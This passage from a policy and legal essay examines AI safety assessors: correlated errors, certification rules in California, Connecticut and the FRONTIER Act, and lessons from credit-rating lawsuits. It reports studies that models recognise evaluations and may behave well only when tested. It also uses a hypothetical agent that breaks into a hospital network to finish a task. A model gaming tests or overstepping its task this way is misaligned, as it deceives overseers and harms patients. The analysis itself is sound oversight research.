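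Rules can have the same effect. Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad found in 2011 that when corporate bonds fell below investment grade, American insurers under more pressure from capital rules were more likely to sell them. The prices of the bonds most exposed to such selling dropped and later recovered, which suggests that forced sales had pushed the prices below what the bonds were worth.

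AI certification could also create cliffs, where one assessor's decision forces many organisations to act at once. Suppose insurers, government departments and hospitals all require a valid certificate for any AI model they use, and an assessor withdraws the certificate of a popular one. Thousands of organisations would have to stop using it on the same day. If the assessor has found that the model can escape its developer's control, stopping all use at once is what the rule is meant to achieve. But if the fault affects only one kind of use, stopping every use could do more harm than the fault.

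The prospect of such a shutdown may also influence the assessor. An assessor that knows a bad result would interrupt hospitals and ruin a client has a reason to wait for more evidence, and waiting is dangerous if the flaw is real. An unfavourable finding becomes harder to publish as more decisions depend on it.

### Whether AI assessors would make the same mistakes

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from the materials that assessors use.

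Much of the field runs its tests on the same software. Britain's AI Security Institute released a free testing framework called Inspect in 2024, and both METR and Apollo Research have adopted it. Sharing a framework is less serious than sharing tests, because each assessor can still write its own tasks. A bug in Inspect could distort many results at once, but with so many users, someone is more likely to notice it.

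Faults in a popular benchmark are more worrying, because they can last for years. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions published in 2020, became one of the most quoted measures of what language models know. For a 2025 conference paper, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had experts recheck a sample of the questions and found errors in 57% of the virology questions examined. Even assessors independent of the developer would have inherited those errors if they had used the questions to judge a model's knowledge of viruses.

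Assessors also share the AI models that help them. A test of an AI agent can produce far more text than people can read, so assessors often have another language model grade the results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives reason to doubt that using judges from two different companies is a safeguard. The study compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

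Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that a language model used as a judge gives better marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. A judge may therefore be most lenient about the faults it shares, which are the ones an assessor most needs it to catch. Assessors will want the most capable judge available, and if capable models keep growing more alike, the judges they choose could become less varied as they improve.

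There is some contrary evidence. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For those tasks, an assessor could choose judge models that disagree with each other without losing accuracy. Assessors may have fewer such choices among frontier language models, because only a few companies build them, often training them on much of the same text.

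The most troubling source of shared error is the model under assessment. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can mislead several assessors at once, even if each wrote its own scenarios. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

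A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. But if it does both, another behavioural test is a weak check on the first. Other kinds of evidence should be more useful, such as Goodfire's analysis of a model's internal workings or records of its ordinary use. OpenAI's four assessors are more varied in this respect than four firms that all interview the model. Internal analysis also misses things, but there is no obvious reason it would miss the same things as behavioural tests.

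### What the new laws encourage

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five assessors for a pilot programme, according to an official analysis of HB 5222 by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The provisions replace similar ones in SB 5. The cap resembles the SEC's short list of recognised rating agencies, but it may be harmless in a pilot, which the state will evaluate before deciding what to do next. Five assessors with different methods would offer more protection than fifty that all use the same method. To find out whether the approved assessors' methods differ in practice, the evaluation could give them all the same system and compare what they miss.

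California's SB 813 has some provisions that encourage variety in assessment methods and others that encourage uniformity. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires each applicant for IVO status to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Approved IVOs must also send the state a yearly summary of their methods, so an official could see whether those methods were becoming alike. But the state must, where practicable, align its criteria with existing auditing standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". It must also avoid duplicate work by accepting audits that companies obtained to satisfy similar requirements elsewhere, if those audits meet California's own requirements.

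Accepting existing audits saves money, and a company that has just had a good one shouldn't have to buy another like it. But a regulator in California, a regulator in another state, an insurer and a court may then all rely on the same report. Each might take the others' acceptance as a sign that the report is sound, although none of them has checked it, and a mistake in it would affect all four decisions.

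The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also let assessors choose their methods. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan that describes its benchmarks and how it will keep them up to date, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. These provisions favour variety. Others could reduce it:

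- The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, taking "best practices" into account. If the requirements are detailed, assessors may do what the rule lists and little else.
- Assessors could subcontract parts of the work to specialists. Three licensed organisations might all send their biological tests to the same laboratory, which would make them one assessor for that risk. The plans must name the proposed subcontractors, so the Under Secretary could at least spot the overlap.
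- A very large developer would have to retain only one IVO, which leaves its blind spots uncovered unless somebody orders another assessment.

The Under Secretary could order an assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a finding. The bill does not require that a different organisation do this work or that it use different methods. Repeating the first assessment exactly would test whether the assessor was diligent, but the Under Secretary would have to ask for a new approach to test the assessor's judgement.

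The threat of revocation could also unintentionally encourage assessors to use the same methods. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. An assessor that used an unusual method and failed would probably lose its licence. But if every assessor used the same method and failed, the government could hardly revoke every licence, because nobody would be left to do the assessments that the law requires.

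### The price of variety

Common tests have advantages when developers can shop for favourable ratings. Suppose a developer with a dangerously flawed model can choose among three assessors, each with a 10% chance of missing the flaw. The effect of using varied tests depends on whether the developer needs one favourable result or all three.

| The flawed model passes if | Assessors' errors are independent | Assessors' errors are identical |
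|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three approves it | 27.1% | 10% |
| All three approve it | 0.1% | 10% |

In the first row, variety helps the developer, who has three chances to find an assessor that makes a mistake. Identical tests remove the advantage of shopping around because every assessor gives the same answer. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the first row than to the second, since the developer picks one IVO from a group that may use different methods. The developer would not see all the results before choosing, but over time it could learn which assessors tend to overlook which problems.

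The second row also has a drawback. If each assessor wrongly rejects a safe model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a safe model will fail at least one of three assessments 14% of the time. Developers would complain, with some justification, and officials would have to decide which assessor was right.

Common tests also make models easier to compare. If each assessor invents its own test, a hospital comparing two models may be unable to tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the tests. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted California to rely on international standards partly for this reason. But in the same letter it warned that state approval of assessors could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. An international standard could do the same on a larger scale if it set the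 tests before anyone knew which ones worked.

Increasing the variety of assessors may also mean admitting worse ones. In the SEC's staff report, examiners found that a senior salesperson at one small rating agency had discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings. The agency then held an unscheduled committee meeting to do so. It denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings. Large agencies had compliance failures too, so neither being large nor being new guarantees quality. One good method can also be better than two poor ones. A method that misses 3% of flaws will outperform two independent methods that each miss 30%, because 9% of flaws would get past both (0.3 × 0.3).

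Some recent papers on algorithms are also less critical of monoculture than the early work was. Raghavan, who helped to formalise the worry, has since co-written a partial defence of the practice, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm throughout a field fail, and that the remaining ones have some force but are not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

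These results suggest that not every monoculture is a disaster, but they apply poorly to safety assessments. Hedden and Raghavan mainly discuss decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, where critics fear that one algorithm will shut the same person out everywhere. When an employer wrongly rejects a good applicant, the applicant can usually work elsewhere and the employer can hire somebody else. If an assessor wrongly passes a dangerous model, there may be no later decision that corrects the error.

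Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise: audits follow a standard process and reports have a standard structure, but auditors choose their own methods. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The compromise would let a regulator compare the scope of two audits and the confidence behind them, though not their scores. A small set of common tests could supply comparable scores, provided assessors also had time and money to look for problems those tests miss. The regulator would still need staff who could interpret a disagreement between two competent assessors.

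## How assessors disclaim responsibility and how courts have responded

Officials who compare two assessments have to read the assessors' disclaimers as well as their findings. Most assessors include disclaimers that limit what readers may conclude from a report, or what anyone may claim if it turns out to be wrong. Some of these make the report more informative, and some only protect the assessor. Credit rating agencies used both kinds, and investors who had lost money on badly rated securities asked the courts to decide how much the disclaimers protected the agencies.

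### Three kinds of limiting language

People often use "disclaimer" for three things that have different effects. A scope statement describes what the assessor examined and what it left out. In a disclaimer in the strict sense, the assessor tells readers not to rely on the result. A contractual cap limits the damages the assessor will pay its client if the work is careless.

Suppose the assessor in the hospital's case spent two weeks testing the model's safeguards, in English only, for a fee of $400,000. If the report gives those details, a reader can tell that the result means little for an attacker who writes in Portuguese. A sentence forbidding everyone but the developer to rely on the report gives no such information, because the assessor could attach it to an excellent report or a worthless one. A liability cap would appear only in the assessor's contract with the developer, which the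 hospital never signed, so it would not normally limit the hospital's claim.

Scope statements are good practice, and Brundage and colleagues want one for every finding. But an assessor can narrow its scope until it leaves out much of what readers want to know, as EY did with Google Play's algorithms.

All three kinds have different consequences once the law itself relies on the result. The last column of the table assumes a safe harbour.

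| Limiting language | If readers decide for themselves | If a favourable result protects the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: English only | Readers discount the result for other languages | The protection may extend to attacks that nobody tested |
| Disclaimer: nobody else may rely on the report | Readers look for other evidence | The court has to rely on the report anyway |
| Cap: damages no higher than the fee | The developer bears most of the cost of a bad assessment | The developer bears little of it, and the hospital bears the rest |

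A legislature can solve the scope problem by limiting the developer's protection from liability to the risks that the assessor tested. The disclaimer is harder to accommodate, because a judge who gives the result any weight goes against the assessor's instruction not to rely on it.

### Ratings as opinions

Rating agencies described their grades as opinions, which gave them two defences in American courts. An ordinary misrepresentation claim requires a false statement about a past or existing fact, and a forecast of default does not seem to be one. The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits lawsuits over statements on matters of public concern. A publisher of such a statement is generally liable only for "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. An agency that had only been careless could hope to avoid liability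 under either rule.

Moody's president, William Dwyer, said in 1996 that the company's livelihood depended on this constitutional protection, according to Education Week (1996). He was welcoming a trial judge's decision in a case brought by a Colorado school district.

In October 1993, the Jefferson County School District refinanced some of its debt and hired two agencies other than Moody's to rate the new bonds. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an unsolicited article giving the district's debt a "negative outlook". Orders stopped, some buyers cancelled, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate. It put its loss at $769,000 and alleged that Moody's was punishing it for using competitors.

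In *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's. Judge Henry reasoned that two competent analysts could weigh the same facts differently, so nobody could prove a phrase as vague as "negative outlook" false. The alleged motive made no difference, because the First Amendment also protects opinions published out of ill will. But Henry warned that calling a statement an "opinion" was not enough by itself to avoid liability. Moody's sold its opinions much as a lawyer sells an opinion on who owns a house, and an opinion with materially false components could still lead to liability.

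The school district sued over a harsh opinion, unlike the investors who sued after 2008 over generous ones. In AI, a developer suing an assessor over a critical report would be in the school district's position. A strong free-speech defence is valuable in such cases because a small nonprofit that could not get them dismissed early might soften its findings to avoid being sued.

#### Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley

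The investors' cases concerned structured investment vehicles (SIVs), companies that borrowed short-term, bought longer-term assets such as mortgage bonds, and kept the difference in interest. One SIV, Cheyne, launched in August 2005 with top ratings from S&P and Moody's on its senior notes. It failed two years later, and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and other institutions sued the two agencies and Morgan Stanley, which had arranged the deal.

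The agencies replied that the First Amendment protected their ratings and that nobody could sue over an opinion, according to The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009). Judge Shira Scheindlin let the fraud claims go ahead in September 2009. She agreed that ratings usually have constitutional protection, but Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings* quotes her refusal to extend it to ratings that an agency had sent to a select group of investors rather than to the public.

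Three years later the agencies asked for judgment without a trial. Scheindlin (2012), in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated*, called ratings "fact-based opinions". An agency that publishes a rating is claiming to have analysed data and reached a conclusion from it. It can therefore commit fraud, but only if it did not believe the rating and the rating was false or misleading. The collapse of the notes was not enough to prove this, but the investors also had an expert and damaging statements by the agencies' employees, and Scheindlin thought this evidence sufficient for a jury to consider.

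The investors settled with both agencies and Morgan Stanley in April 2013, two weeks before trial, according to their lawyers at Robbins Geller.

Scheindlin had dismissed the main fraud claim against Morgan Stanley, although the bank had hired the agencies and distributed their ratings to investors. Under New York law the ratings were the agencies' statements alone, so Morgan Stanley could at most have aided a fraud. If courts treated AI assessments the same way, a developer that published a favourable report would not be liable for it as its own statement.

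### Disclaimers in court

CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, had also bought Cheyne's notes. It invested about $1.3 billion in Cheyne and two other top-rated SIVs and lost perhaps as much as $1 billion. It sued the rating agencies for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not dishonesty.

The agencies tried to end the case early under a California statute against meritless lawsuits over public speech. The California Court of Appeal's *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc* (2014) therefore decided only whether CalPERS had enough evidence to continue. It found that CalPERS did, on each point the agencies disputed:

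- **Opinion or fact.** Courts may treat a professional opinion as a statement of fact if the professional has superior knowledge. Former employees described how the agencies set requirements for the SIVs' portfolios. The contents were so secret that even Moody's shared them internally only as needed.
- **Carelessness.** The agencies had assumed that an SIV unable to borrow in a frozen market could raise cash by selling its assets in the same market. Ann Rutledge, an expert who had once worked at Moody's, found no logical or empirical basis for this.
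- **Duty.** California limits such claims to people whom the professional meant to influence in a particular type of transaction. Only certain large investors could legally buy the notes, so the agencies knew who their readers were.
- **Reliance.** CalPERS's own rules forbade its managers to buy such notes without a minimum rating.

The agencies' fees were further evidence of why they might have been careless. They earned between $300,000 and $1 million for rating an SIV, compared with about $50,000 for a municipal bond of similar size, and often received the full amount only if the notes went on sale.

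The agencies pointed to their disclaimers. Moody's told users on its website that they "should not rely on any credit rating" when making an investment decision. The sale documents also required each buyer to declare that it had investigated the notes independently.

The court replied that these warnings were comprehensive but did not address the complaint, which was that the agencies had no reasonable basis for their ratings. An investor who has agreed to make its own decision may still assume that the expert did the analysis behind its opinion. Under California law, the investor loses its claim only if trusting the expert was irrational given what the investor knew. Senior executives had also undermined the disclaimers. An S&P executive had said publicly that "ratings matter", and the head of Moody's had told Congress that investors in structured finance did not have enough data to do their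 own analysis.

The court postponed the free-speech question because it was unclear how public the ratings had been. It also refused to dismiss the case under a 2006 federal act that forbids states to regulate "the substance of credit ratings", because the act did not clearly bar private lawsuits over misleading ratings. The agencies could raise the point again later. A legislature that wants to protect AI assessors' choice of methods without protecting careless work should therefore address lawsuits explicitly.

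CalPERS settled with S&P for $125 million in 2015 and with Moody's for $130 million in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CalPERS settles with Moody's for $130 million in ratings case* (2016). The $255 million total is about a quarter of the highest estimate of the fund's loss. The fund had spent more than six years in court, and no judge or jury decided whether the agencies had been negligent.

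Other investors lost their negligent misrepresentation claims against Moody's and the owner of S&P in a different case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of those claims in 2012 because New York law applied. New York requires a relationship close to a contract, which most people who read a published rating don't have with the rating agency. An AI assessor's liability could likewise depend on which state's law a court applies.

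#### Bathurst

The Australian case went to judgment. It concerned notes called constant proportion debt obligations, which used borrowed money to bet that large companies would not default, and increased the bet after losses. ABN Amro created the notes, S&P rated them AAA, and a financial firm sold them to 13 local councils in New South Wales between November 2006 and June 2007. They soon fell to less than a tenth of their purchase price, according to the UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Federal Court Awards Damages in Decision Against Credit Rating Agency*.

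According to InsureReinsure, S&P argued that its ratings were merely opinions and that only the most imprudent investor would rely on them alone. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, Justice Jagot (2012) rejected this defence and found that the rating was misleading and that S&P had breached a duty of care to the councils. Among other mistakes, S&P had accepted ABN Amro's figure for how much the price of credit fluctuates instead of calculating its own. An AI assessor that accepts a developer's account of its safeguards without checking it would take a similar risk.

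In June 2014, three appeal judges unanimously upheld a rating agency's liability to investors, according to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014). The Federal Court of Australia lists the effect of disclaimers and the danger of unlimited liability to unknown people among the issues in the appeal.

The ruling may not help every investor. CMS's *Financial lines* concludes that a claim would be much harder if the buyer could assess the risk itself or pay for advice, or if the product were less complex. CalPERS was more sophisticated than a local council, but it could not see what the SIVs held. In both cases, the investors had a better claim because they could not easily check the rating.

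This reasoning matters for embedded AI assessments. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study. If an assessor told readers to investigate for themselves when they could not see such evidence, a Californian court might give the warning little weight. However, METR publishes its conclusions to everyone, on a matter of obvious public concern, so it would have a much better free-speech defence than the agencies had. An assessor that sent a confidential certificate only to a developer's customers would have a weaker defence than METR.

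### Government lawsuits and new statutes

Governments recovered far more from the agencies than CalPERS did. The US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 over ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It mainly challenged S&P's claims about itself, so it did not need to show that a disclaimer had failed. S&P had told the public that its ratings were independent and objective, but the government alleged that it let commercial interests influence them. S&P argued that its claims were too general for anyone to take literally, but the judge let the case continue.

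S&P settled two years later, paying $687.5 million to the Justice Department and the same amount to 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to Mortgage Daily. The total of $1.375 billion is eleven times what CalPERS received from S&P. Fortune (2015) reports that the company said it wanted to avoid the delay and expense of further litigation. Moody's reached a similar settlement in January 2017 for about $864 million. Both companies accepted a statement of facts without admitting that they had broken the law.

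An AI assessor's claims about its own independence can create more legal risk than its technical findings. An assessor that openly discloses who paid it and who edited its report is less exposed to this kind of lawsuit.

Legislators also tried to make private claims easier. Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, applies the securities laws' penalties to rating agencies' statements just as it does to statements by auditors and securities analysts. It also makes a securities-fraud case easier to begin. An investor can describe facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security, or to get reasonable verification of the facts its method relied on. The investor need not show at that stage that the agency disbelieved its rating.

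Langenbucher notes that this change has had limited effect in practice. One likely reason is that investors still have to prove more than carelessness, as well as the other elements of fraud, including that the rating caused the loss. In the same reform, Congress repealed the SEC's Rule 436(g), which had protected agencies from another form of liability.

In 2013, the European Union added a separate right to damages to its regulation on rating agencies. Article 35a lets an investor or issuer sue an agency that broke certain of the regulation's rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. An investor must also have reasonably relied on the rating. A bank that bought a bond solely because of its rating might fail this test, since financial institutions must not rely on ratings mechanically under the same regulation.

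Article 35a also lets an agency limit its liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it. A complete exclusion has no effect. This rule would suit AI assessments too, because it would let assessors honestly state the scope of their work but stop them from refusing all responsibility.

CMS wondered in 2014 how many investors, if any, would use the new right, and few seem to have done so. Gross negligence is hard to prove, especially since the agency holds most of the evidence. National courts also decide what many of the article's key terms mean, so a claim that succeeds in one country might fail in another.

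### What AI assessors write

The limits that AI assessors publish mostly describe the scope of their work. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 covered only a few specific routes to catastrophe, and METR acknowledged that its conclusions depended partly on assurances from OpenAI. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Readers can use these details to decide how far to trust the result.

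Lack of time often limits assessments. When the British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they called their findings preliminary and said that more time and resources might have led to further conclusions.

Apollo Research went further in early 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model often said it was probably being tested, so Apollo doubted that the model's good behaviour meant much, and better experiments would have taken a long time to design. Apollo gave no formal assessment and advised readers not to count its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Unlike a standard disclaimer, this one came with a specific reason. If the law had required an assessment before release, Apollo's caution would have delayed the model or sent Anthropic to a less scrupulous assessor.

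Government institutes disclaim approval of a model more than the accuracy of their findings, so an institute can stand behind every measurement in a report and still refuse to call the model safe. Britain's AI Security Institute said in its early policy papers that it is not a regulator and does not aim to designate any system as safe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose technical reports routinely include a notice that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement.

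Commercial certificates are also limited in scope. The international rules for certifiers require a certificate to state what it covers, and forbid a certified company to display the certifier's mark on a product as if the product itself had passed. Schellman's certificate for Anthropic therefore does not certify any Claude model. A statute that accepted such a certificate as proof of a model's safety would contradict the rules for certifiers.

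Outright refusals of responsibility are more typical of accounting firms, such as the auditors of Europe's online platforms. Accounting and certification firms also commonly use liability caps, which are the hardest to study because most are in private contracts. As commercial firms take on more AI assessments, they will probably use both refusals and caps there too.

### Whether somebody has to be responsible

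Critics of regulatory reliance argue that if an assessment is legally decisive, someone should be responsible for it. Before 2008, bank capital rules gave AAA credit ratings legal force even though the agencies that issued them told readers to do their own research, which shows that the law can make an assessment decisive without anyone taking responsibility for it. The critics' objection is therefore about how the law should work, and it is most persuasive where the assessment protects the developer.

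If a court merely takes the assessment into account, the hospital can still sue the developer, so the assessor's disclaimer does the hospital limited harm. Under a safe harbour, the hospital loses that claim. If a disclaimer or statutory immunity also protects the assessor, the hospital may have nobody left to sue.

Legislators could keep the developer liable, make the assessor liable, or have the state pay. Simply declaring that someone remains responsible, as the Comptroller of the Currency did in a 1936 reply to Missouri's bankers, may achieve little.

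The rating cases are also less useful to victims of AI than to investors. CalPERS and the Australian councils could argue that they had trusted a rating when they bought investments. The hospital had probably never heard of the assessment, so even if a court struck out the assessor's disclaimer, the hospital could not say the assessment had misled it and would need a different kind of claim.

Making assessors pay for all losses can expose them to liability far larger than their fees. Suppose an assessor charges $400,000, and there is a 0.5% chance that a careless mistake on its part leads to a $200 million loss. Its expected liability is $1 million (0.005 × $200 million), two and a half times the fee. It would have to charge far more, find an insurer, narrow its scope or stop doing the work. Langenbucher quotes a 1931 judicial warning against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate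 time to an indeterminate class". She also describes an "expectations gap" in auditing, where the public expects auditors to catch every error although they lack both the mandate and the powers to do so.

Assessors can reply that they did not write their reports to serve as legal clearance. METR and Apollo Research investigate particular questions, often under conditions set by the developer, and publish what they find. If a legislature later treats one of those reports as proof that a model is safe, the legislature has made that judgement, and it would be unfair to hold the assessor responsible for it.

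Rating agencies gave a similar answer, but it was less convincing because they profited from the reliance they warned against. The same distinction applies to AI assessors. An organisation that applies for a government licence, or sells a certificate because the law rewards it, knows how others will use its work and can set its price accordingly. A nonprofit that publishes research without charging a fee isn't paid for that use. If courts treated it as though it were, it would probably publish less and copy the accountants' disclaimers.

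## Who can be held liable when an approved system causes harm

Victims of an accident involving an approved AI system could seek compensation from the developer, the assessor, or the government that relied on the assessment. A liability gap exists only if they cannot in practice collect from any of the three. A statute, ordinary legal doctrine, or bankruptcy may prevent them from collecting.

Victims are usually left with no one they can realistically sue when something protects both the developer and the assessor, because governments are hard to sue almost everywhere. This condition is stricter than many complaints about missing responsibility imply. If a law protects only the assessor, victims can still sue the developer, which usually has more money, and if it protects only the developer, they can still sue the assessor.

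The first version of California's SB 813 would probably have left some victims with no one to hold liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, gives the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the developer or the car company liable, because the certificate was a defence to everything except intentional misconduct. The assessor that wrongly certified the application would have risked only the loss of its state designation.

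The committee thought this left the Attorney General, who would have designated the assessor, as a potential defendant. That claim would probably have failed too, because California's Government Code protects public bodies from most lawsuits over discretionary decisions to grant, refuse or revoke a licence or similar approval.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also worried that the defence would make it legally safer for companies that use AI not to investigate certified systems. A company that investigated might find a danger that made its later conduct look intentional.

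### One attack under several laws

A variant of the hospital case shows how much the later laws and bills differ. A small company gives an approved AI agent a routine task, and the agent, unsupervised, breaks into a hospital's network to complete it. Patient monitors fail and one patient is seriously injured. The hospital loses $10 million ($2 million in ruined equipment and $8 million in cancelled operations and recovery work), and the small company has no money.

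The table gives the patient's prospects. The hospital's are usually worse.

| Law | Claim against the developer | Claim against the assessor | Claim against the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Only for intentional misconduct | Probably the same | Very unlikely to succeed |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Yes, if the patient has evidence of carelessness | Possible under ordinary law | Very unlikely to succeed |
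| SB 813 as enacted | Yes, with the audit as evidence | Possible under ordinary law | Very unlikely to succeed |
| FRONTIER Act, one victim | Yes, under state law | Probably possible under ordinary law | Unlikely to succeed |
| FRONTIER Act, more than 50 victims | Yes, under state law | Only for willful misconduct | Unlikely to succeed |
| EU law from 9 December 2026 | Yes, without proof of carelessness | Depends on the country | Unlikely to succeed |

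#### The 2025 presumption

According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the presumption of reasonable care that replaced the defence applied if an approved assessor's certificate was in force when the injury happened. It covered claims for personal injury and property damage. Only developers could use it, so the car company in the committee's example would have lost its protection.

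A claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. California's stronger kind of presumption makes the other side prove the opposite, while its weaker kind disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding. The bill's wording fits the weaker kind better, so the certificate might have defeated only claimants with almost no evidence of carelessness.

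The presumption also concerned only care, so it would not have affected claims that don't depend on care. California holds makers of defective products strictly liable, so an injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed.

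The hospital would face a different obstacle, because California generally doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they had lost merely because residents moved away. The hospital could claim for its ruined equipment, but to recover the other $8 million, it would have to connect that loss to the equipment damage. Part of its loss might therefore go uncompensated even if no law shielded anyone from liability.

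#### SB 813 as enacted

Under the enacted law, the patient sues the developer for negligence as if SB 813 did not exist, except that the jury may hear about an audit. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025. They told the Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already weigh a company's compliance with good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad.

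A separate California law, AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had noted concerns that existing law might be inadequate for such cases. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care.

The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, gives IVOs no immunity. But a patient's claim for negligent misrepresentation, which investors brought against rating agencies, would fail because the patient never relied on the assessor's report.

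A better theory is negligent undertaking. Many American courts, including California's, follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law. A firm that performs a service for a client may owe a duty to strangers if it should recognise that the service is necessary for their protection. If the firm is careless, it is liable for resulting physical harm in any of these situations:

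- Its carelessness increased the risk.
- It had taken over a duty that its client owed to the victim.
- The client or the victim relied on its work, and the harm followed from that reliance.

The last of these helps the patient because the *developer's* reliance is enough. If the developer released the agent because the assessor had cleared it, the patient doesn't need to have heard of the assessment.

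American courts have applied the rule to product testers. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware let a worker injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories for carelessly approving the extinguisher's design. But the duty covers only the task the firm took on. In 1998 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by women with silicone breast implants against Dow Chemical, which had researched silicones for the company that made the implants. The court held that Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe. An AI assessor would make the same argument, and a precise statement of the assessment's scope would strengthen it.

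### The FRONTIER Act's immunity

The FRONTIER Act would change the assessor's position much more than the developer's. Section 5(q) of the bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives has published in full, contains a liability shield for IVOs. The larger discussion draft that preceded it in June also had one, which Cobun Zweifel-Keegan described in *A view from DC*. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

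1. The IVO must have held a federal licence at the time of the assessment. Losing the licence later, even for bad work, does not remove the immunity.
2. The claim must be for a loss connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model that the IVO assessed. If so, the IVO is immune under both federal and state law.
3. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The injured person, or a representative, may then sue.
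4. The claimant must prove the misconduct, and that it caused the injury, by clear and convincing evidence. This means showing that both are highly probable, where most civil claims need only be more likely true than not.
5. An IVO that followed its duties under the section and the Under Secretary's rules, guidelines and recommendations has not committed willful misconduct, whatever else the claimant proves.
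6. Only a federal court can hear the case. The claimant cannot demand the IVO's documents until the judge has ruled on any early motion to dismiss.

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The wrongdoer must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing that there was no legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. An assessor that skipped a promised test because its staff were busy would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The 2005 law also set up a programme to compensate people seriously injured by the protected products, but the bill contains no such programme.

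The exception never covers property damage. If an IVO took a bribe to pass a dangerous model and a catastrophe followed, injured people could try to sue the IVO, but a hospital that lost its equipment could not. The bill prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil penalties for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. The IVO could lose its licence, and its staff might be prosecuted under the general federal law against false statements to the government, but neither outcome would compensate the hospital.

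#### Whether the hospital's case counts as catastrophic

The agent carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is the kind of conduct the bill covers. But harm to one patient and $10 million of damage are far below the bill's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. On the natural reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, so the immunity does not apply.

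An IVO could contest this, because the definition describes a risk rather than a result and the immunity extends to losses "relating to" that risk materialising. It could argue that the model carried a foreseeable risk of mass harm and that the attack was that risk materialising on a small scale. Courts would probably find this argument strained, because it would extend an immunity for catastrophes to almost any accident with a dangerous model. The drafters could remove the doubt by limiting the immunity to harm that actually exceeded the thresholds.

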